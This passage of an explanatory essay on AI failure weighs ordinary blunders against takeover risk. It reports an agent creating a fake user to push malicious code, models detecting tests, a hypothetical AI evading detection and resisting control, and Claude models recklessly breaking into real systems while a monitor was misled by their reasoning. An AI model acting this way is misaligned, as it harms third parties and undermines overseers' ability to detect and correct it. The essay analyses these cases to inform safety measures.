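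The argument starts from Hinton's point that an intelligent system need not want what people want. Training rewards a model for high scores, and a capable model may learn to get them in ways its developers never intended. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports Christiano's example of a British government test in which a Claude agent created a fake user to help persuade a person to accept its malicious code. Testing may not reveal such tendencies. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that models can notice a test and adjust their behaviour to it. A system that wanted to resist control could also recruit human allies, play governments and companies off against each other, and leave the public unsure who was causing the trouble.

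In the formula for expected loss, c is the chance that someone catches a failure in time. An inattentive radiologist may overlook a misread scan, but a system that makes an ordinary blunder doesn't try to hide it. A competent system with the wrong aims could deliberately lower c, and it would have the most reason to do so when the loss, S, was largest.

Even a small chance of takeover can outweigh a great many blunders. Suppose AI blunders killed a million people a year, far more than anyone has recorded, and a takeover would kill half of humanity, or about four billion people. The expected deaths are then equal if the yearly chance of a takeover is

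$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{4{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.025\%$$

or one in 4,000. At Christiano's 10%, the takeover is 400 times worse in expectation. For someone who thinks the chance is one in 100,000, the blunders are 25 times worse.

Most of the disagreement is therefore about a probability that nobody can measure. Christiano's figures are judgements, and other informed people give very different ones. Mullainathan's warning about long runs of good decisions applies here too. Years without a takeover are weak evidence about the chance of one, especially when the systems of those years were much weaker than the next ones will be.

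### Which premises no longer hold

Mullainathan attributed machine stupidity to the difference between specific and general intelligence, and Mitchell wrote that a pile of narrow intelligences would never add up to a general one. In 2026 general-purpose models proved research theorems and learned unfamiliar games without instructions. People can debate whether this is general intelligence, but the argument that machines are too narrow to be dangerous no longer works.

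Mitchell also thought that people tend to overestimate advances in AI, which proved a poor guide to the seven years after her book. Her examples of work that still needed human help included driving in a crowded city. Waymo's cars now do this with nobody at the wheel, though they still send queries to remote assistants. Her ranking of near-term worries assumed that superintelligence was distant. That was reasonable in 2019, but it is now one of the main points in dispute, and Hinton says superintelligence is closer than he ever believed.

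Despite the progress of 2026, AI abilities are still uneven, models can still be confidently wrong, and people still trust them too much. All of this can be true of a machine that is generally intelligent, as long as it is wrong in some situations where people rely on it.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If very capable models fail, they might pursue a wrong goal consistently or they might fail in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which is more common. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

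$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and close to 1 if almost all its mistakes are random.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, with up to 32 billion weights. The tasks included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When the researchers divided the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half, the longer attempts were also more incoherent, although about equally accurate. The difficulty of questions that take longer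 is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Model size had a less clear effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors, and on easy questions a smaller share of those errors was haphazard. On the hardest questions that share stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, up to the 32 that the researchers tried. An agent acting in the real world usually can't average its actions this way, because it can't undo one attempt before making the next.

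Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would support Mullainathan's argument, but there are good reasons to be cautious about drawing that conclusion from their results.

One reason is the measure itself. On the programming tasks, a model's code scored 1 for each test it passed and 0 for each it failed. If the model passes a particular test with probability p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is

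$$\frac{p(1-p)}{(1-p)^2 + p(1-p)} = p$$

For a single test, then, error-incoherence is simply the pass rate. A model that passes 99.9% of the time scores 0.999, almost as incoherent as possible, even though it hardly ever fails. The online critique *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes the same objection more generally, and adds that a rock would count as extremely coherent. (This doesn't explain away the finding about length. Pass rates usually fall as tasks get longer, which by this formula should lower incoherence.)

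The critique also points out that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. In the Gemma 3 family, incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions. In a reply, the researchers conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing overstated the implications for AI safety. They also said they hadn't studied whether the errors within a single attempt are consistent with one another. This matters a great deal for takeover, because a model that pursued a harmful goal with great determination in one attempt out of ten would score 0.9 for incoherence.

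The study also doesn't test Christiano's scenario, in which training rewards something different from what people want. Its tasks had clear right answers, so the two differed little. Hägele and colleagues say that where the two do differ, they would expect consistent error to dominate as models become more capable.

### Break-ins during a simulated exercise

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes failures that are hard to classify as either machine stupidity or machine intelligence. In four incidents, Claude models were doing exercises that required them to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access, and they broke into real outside systems.

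In its first account, in July, Anthropic wrote that the models had treated the real systems as part of the exercise, and it considered the incidents closer to operational failures. In September it withdrew that view, saying it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It now found *biased reasoning*, which favoured whatever conclusion let the model continue, and *recklessness*, a willingness to risk harm to finish the task.

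The researchers replayed the incidents from chosen points, changed what the model saw, and recorded how often it went ahead. These are the results for two of the models.

| Model | What the researchers added | Went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Evidence that the company was real | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
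| Claude Opus 4.7 | An instruction forbidding access | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Nothing | about 45% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Stronger evidence that the system was real | about 45% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was real | 0% |

Opus 4.7 had correctly recognised a real company but assumed it had permission to attack the company, partly because its name was nearly identical to the fictional company's. Signs that the model lacked permission made a large difference. This looks mostly like a failure of judgement, though a careless one, since the model questioned its permission in only 1.5% of replays.

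Mythos 5's behavior is more troubling. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. In replays of one decision point, stronger evidence raised the share in which the model wrote that the system might be real from about 11% to 88%, yet it went ahead just as often. If a false belief had been causing it to go ahead, weakening that belief should have made it do so less often.

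A sincere mistake about the facts wouldn't fully excuse the model either. Let p be the chance that the target is real, H the harm of attacking a real one, and V the value of finishing the exercise. Going ahead makes sense only if

$$p < \frac{V}{H}$$

If attacking a real company is 1,000 times as bad as failing a practice exercise, the model should stop whenever the chance that the company is real is above 0.1%. When the researchers paused one replay and asked, Mythos 5 put that chance at 5%. They asked why it was continuing, and it lowered its estimate to 1 or 2%. It also argued that its next step wasn't the harmful one, which was a fair point about that step but not about the whole plan. By any of its own estimates, it gave too little weight to the possible victims, which is a fault in its values.

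But the models' actions don't seem to have come from an intent to do harm. Mythos 5 abandoned its original route in every replay where it was plainly told the system was real, although in 22% it then looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan. A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped it 90% of the time if it had just read the reminder, and 40% of the time if it had taken three turns since. Another model, an early version of Opus 4.6, tried to give up when its task became impossible, but the command to do so didn't work. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence, and has arranged for METR, an outside evaluator, to investigate independently.

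The failure therefore involved both judgement and values, in proportions that differed between the models. Anthropic had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its limits, so this was an edge case for its tests and quite possibly for its training. Google DeepMind distinguishes a mistake from misalignment by whether the system knowingly acts against its developers' intent, but the evidence about what Mythos 5 "knew" is contradictory.

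Anthropic later built a simulated version of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs respectively, and only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated. It is therefore hard to know how they would behave in a real one.

These incidents also weaken the contrast between stupidity and intelligence. A less capable model could have made the same misjudgement about where it was, but would probably have failed to break in. Mythos 5 kept working through almost 1,900 actions, and its skill turned the misjudgement into a real intrusion. The same skill made the error harder to catch. Anthropic gave the record to an AI monitor designed to spot sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because the model's written reasoning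 led it to conclude that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

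## What lowers the risk?

The expected loss from blunders is N × q × (1 − c) × S, where N is the number of uses, q is the chance of a blunder on each use, c is the chance of catching a blunder in time, and S is the loss from a blunder that nobody catches. Some measures reduce q or keep the system out of situations where q is high, and others limit S. Hiding a model's reasoning from its monitor, as Anthropic did, is one way to raise c.

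Because the terms multiply, halving q, 1 − c or S halves the expected loss if the other terms stay the same. But the other terms often change, because people check a safer machine less.

### Fewer blunders

The simplest measure is to use a system only in the conditions its developers tested, which engineers call its *operational design domain*. In the earlier hospital example, the new clinic supplied 1% of the scans but 100 of the 199 blunders. If the hospitals left that clinic's scans to radiologists, the AI would make about half as many blunders and still read 99% of the scans. Patients would benefit if the radiologists blundered on fewer than one in 100 of the clinic's scans.

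Rabanser and colleagues note that a less capable system can be highly reliable "within its envelope", meaning the conditions it is meant to handle. A slow shuttle on one fixed route may therefore be safer than a much more capable car that goes anywhere. But someone has to define the envelope in terms that people or software can check. Limiting a system to scans from certain clinics is easy to check because every scan carries its clinic's name, but limiting a car to dry roads is harder because nothing labels a road as slightly damp. Companies also earn more by widening the envelope, and Waymo widened its own in June 2026 by returning to freeways.

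Developers can also add rare situations to the training data. A cyclist carrying a ladder might appear in only one training case in 100,000. If developers add simulated cases until one in 100 shows such a cyclist, mistakes about these cyclists count a thousand times as much in training.

Waymo (2026) describes a simulator built for this purpose, the Waymo World Model. It adapts Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes and was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, so it can simulate things that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado, an elephant, or a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Engineers can describe a scene in words, rearrange the other road users, or replay a real drive with the car acting differently. The simulator produces images for the car's cameras and matching data for its lidar, which measures distance with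 lasers. Unlike the highway simulator that Feng and colleagues used, it could presumably put a mattress in the road.

The company reports no measurement of how much the simulator improves safety. The flood incident in San Antonio came about two months after the announcement, but it is weak evidence about the simulator because that car's software may not have trained on simulated floods. Even if a simulated flood looks realistic, a car must still learn how to respond to it. Simulated scenes may also differ from real ones in ways people can't see, and a network could learn those differences as a new shortcut.

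Training a system on good examples may not fix its bad behaviour. Koopman speculates that retraining sometimes fails because of end-to-end learning, in which a system learns the whole task of driving from data. Engineers then struggle to work out which new examples would correct a particular behaviour.

### Backups that fail differently

A backup system can catch blunders that the main system still makes, but how many it catches depends on how similar the two are. Suppose each fails on a share q of cases, and let ρ be the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Then

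$$P(\text{both fail}) = q^2 + \rho\,q(1-q)$$

Suppose a main system and its backup each fail on one case in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both fail on one case in 100 million. If their failures have a correlation of 0.1, both fail on about one case in 100,000, a thousand times as often. The backup is still worth having, since it catches 90% of the main system's failures. With a correlation of 0.8, it would catch only 20%.

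Two networks trained on similar data tend to fail together because they have the same gaps and shortcuts, as in the earlier example of three networks that all rely on the ruler. For language models, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests that similar internal designs and similar methods of refining the models after pretraining add to the effect of shared internet text.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Agreement was higher between models from the same company,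 and higher between more accurate models even after the researchers controlled for company. Some of the agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would cause two models that gave the same correct answer to be marked wrong.

Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models' answers. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. Someone who buys a second model to check the first should therefore test how often it catches the first model's errors, because its general accuracy is a poor guide to this.

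A backup that works on a different principle from the AI system is less likely to fail at the same time. A biopsy doesn't depend on whether there was a ruler in the photograph of the skin. A simple sensor system that brakes for anything solid ahead doesn't need to recognise a pedestrian. However, it will also brake for harmless things, the problem that led Uber to delay its test car's emergency response.

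### Practice with failures

People can learn to catch a machine's mistakes by experiencing some in training. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this on engineering students who supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. A computer aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid also failed to raise an alarm for two of the ten faults during practice.

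The students then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly and gave no alarm for the tenth. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80% missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who had practised with failures. When the aid missed another fault later, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second missed it too. The first group had learned almost as much from one real failure as the second had from practice, so the benefit of practice was that students learned before the first real failure.

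The training also didn't carry over to a different kind of failure. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of the students accepted the wrong diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. A fifth of those who accepted it had looked up all the information that proved it wrong. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite training, in which practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more carefully but didn't make them watch for missing alarms.

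The exact percentages are uncertain because the analysis included only 23 students. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias, which fits the result for wrong diagnoses better than the result for missing alarms. Trainers would have to include every kind of failure they want people to catch, but they can't include the kinds nobody has thought of, which make up much of a heavy tail.

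Employers can also plant errors in ordinary work. If real errors occur once in 10,000 cases, the ideal searcher in the earlier example misses 94% of errors. Planting about 100 errors in every 10,000 cases would cut that to 51%. This works only if the searcher can't tell planted errors from real ones.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to make people think before they accept an answer. Researchers call such designs *cognitive forcing functions*. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three of them on 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. The three forcing designs required people either to make their own choice first, to wait 30 seconds, or to click for the suggestion.

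| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Over all questions, forcing made almost no difference. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people were right about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and about 67% with forcing. That gap could be noise. If it is real, forcing causes some mistakes when the AI is right and prevents some when it is wrong. That trade-off gets worse as the AI's errors become rarer, unless those errors are also much more serious. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly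 from each other, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of deciding first.

Later experiments with language models are less encouraging. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), participants answered a difficult logic question before seeing advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers had arranged to be wrong half the time. When the advice was wrong, people without further help kept their own answer only 44% of the time. A permanent disclaimer raised this to 56%, and highlighting uncertain words in the advice raised it to 62%. But people who saw the highlights also seemed to reject more good advice, and neither method significantly improved the final answers.

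Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with deliberate errors. In one design, reviewers were asked about the assumptions behind a plan, and in another, what would happen if a step changed. They accepted flawed drafts least often with the question about assumptions and most often with the question about changes, but neither result differed significantly from having no questions. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the question about assumptions was associated with less accurate reviews, so a badly chosen question may make reviewing worse.

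When an AI's advice is good, it may matter little whether doctors see it before or after making their own decision. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 physicians a version of GPT-4 for difficult diagnoses. The physicians scored 85% when they saw its opinion first and 82% when they decided first, a difference that could be due to chance. With ordinary references, they scored 75%. The researchers planted no errors in the advice, so the trial doesn't show which order catches more blunders. They also saw signs that the physician's answer influenced the model's opinion, which should have been independent.

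### Explanations and sources

An explanation can persuade people to accept advice without helping them judge whether it is sound. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) asked people to decide whether beer reviews were positive or negative, with about 100 people in each condition. People alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI alone 84%. Together they reached 89% when the AI showed its answer and its confidence. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer, accuracy was 88%. The highlights made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

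The same happened with logic questions. On book reviews, though, when the AI was wrong, people did about five points better with explanations. They could easily spot most of those mistakes by themselves. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a similar finding, that explanations reduce overreliance when checking an answer is easier than working it out.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the test with chatbot answers. Its 308 participants answered factual questions chosen because most people get them wrong.

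| What the chatbot gave | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. People agreed more often with right answers than with wrong ones only when the answers came with sources, even though they clicked on a source only about a quarter of the time. Explanations can also help people notice an error. Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and people agreed with those 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the consistent ones. A more capable model would presumably contradict itself less, so people would have that clue less often.

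### Smaller losses

A mistake does less harm if someone can undo it, as Jason Lemkin could with Replit's restore function. A company can keep old versions of its data, give an agent a copy to work on, and delay payments for a day so that someone can cancel them. Limits matter most for actions that no one can undo, such as sending a confidential email or giving a patient the wrong drug.

A limit works best when the agent can't override it. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder of the exercise's limits lost much of its effect on Mythos 5 within three turns. Rabanser and colleagues mention that OpenAI's Operator agent once made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A payment card with a $20 limit would have capped the loss whatever the agent did.

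Limits on single actions can still allow large losses. An agent that may refund at most $100 at a time can lose a million dollars overnight by making 10,000 wrong refunds, so it also needs a limit on the total. Strict limits also make an agent less useful, and people who must approve every small step may soon start approving steps without reading them.

In a staged release, a company gives new software to a few users first, which works well against common faults but poorly against rare ones. If Waymo had first given the August software to only 1% of its cars, those cars would have taken about 60 weeks to receive one school-bus citation at the rate estimated earlier. A staged release would have helped only if Waymo had also looked for the fault directly, for example by sending those cars past many stopped school buses.

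The last protection is a safe state, something harmless the system can do when something goes wrong. For a car this is usually to pull over, although stopping in traffic was not safe when many cars did it at once in San Francisco. A hospital can switch the AI off and have people read every scan, if it still has enough of them. In the Swedish screening trial, AI saved 44% of the reading work. If a hospital cut its radiologists by that share and then had to switch the AI off, each remaining radiologist would have almost 80% more reading to do.

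### Reporting, standards and insurance

Companies could learn faster by sharing their failure reports. If ten companies did so, each could learn from ten times as many surprises. For Koopman's long-list car, they could repair nearly 10% of the faults instead of 1%, assuming that their cars shared the same faults and every repair worked.

Reporting rules tend to cover harm that has already happened. The US road regulator, NHTSA, requires companies to report certain crashes of driverless cars, but this doesn't cover a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone, and the agency learned of the Atlanta case from the news. Koopman wants companies to fix an edge case the first time they see it, arguing that aviation didn't become safe by waiting for planes to crash. Recalls make the fault and the promised repair public, but Waymo's recalls showed that the same kind of incident can recur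 after a repair.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is meant to help find faults before release. Koopman led the drafting, so he is not a neutral judge of it. The standard calls for a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for its intended use. For example, the claim that a car stops for school buses might depend on three others: that it recognises the bus, that it reads the signals, and that no other part of the software overrides the decision to wait. Waymo's August software update made the third claim false, and someone who had written that claim down would have had a reason to test it again after the update.

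The standard sets no maximum crash rate, and a company can write a persuasive argument that omits a hazard it did not foresee. Independent assessors can challenge the argument, but they may overlook the same hazard.

Insurance can reward precautions through lower premiums, but insurers have begun to exclude some AI losses instead. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. Correlated failure makes AI losses hard to insure. Suppose 10,000 customers each have a one-in-1,000 chance of a claim every year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year and will rarely see more than 20. If all the customers use one model that fails everywhere at once, the average is still ten a year, but the insurer receives no claims in most years and 10,000 in the year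 the model fails. An exclusion leaves that loss with the customers, who may then take more care, or with victims whom the customers can't afford to pay.

The European Union's AI Act puts some of these precautions into law for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 15 requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Both articles were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, or 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Under a postponement that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, those dates become 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

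For systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Checking separately matters because Skitka's pairs of students, who worked side by side, missed about as much as students working alone.

### Is a human in the loop enough?

Companies often answer concerns about AI errors by saying there is a "human in the loop", meaning that a person reviews the machine's output or can step in. For this safeguard to be enough, the person would have to catch nearly all the serious errors.

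The trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested this idea under favourable conditions. The 44 physicians were free to ignore the AI, and according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, they had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o. Half of them received advice in which the researchers had planted serious errors. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free advice, and their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases instead of 90.5%. Trained professionals with the final say thus let many of the planted errors through. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

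Noticing an error isn't always enough. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. In Austin, a remote assistant could have kept a Waymo car waiting but gave it the wrong answer. Koopman says an assistant may also need to know what happened before the request for help, such as whether a person lying in the road had tripped or been hit by the car.

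So a human in the loop is not sufficient, but can still help. People and the AI together did better than either alone on beer reviews, and the physicians in Everett's trial did better with the AI than without it. A person helps most when the AI's mistakes are easy to see and there is time to check for them.

An organisation can plant errors to measure how many its reviewers catch, rather than assume a catch rate. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to catch about 60 planted errors in a row to show, at 95% confidence, that they catch at least 95% of similar errors. If they miss 20 of the 60, the organisation should use a catch rate of about 67% when it calculates expected loss, and probably a lower rate for kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.
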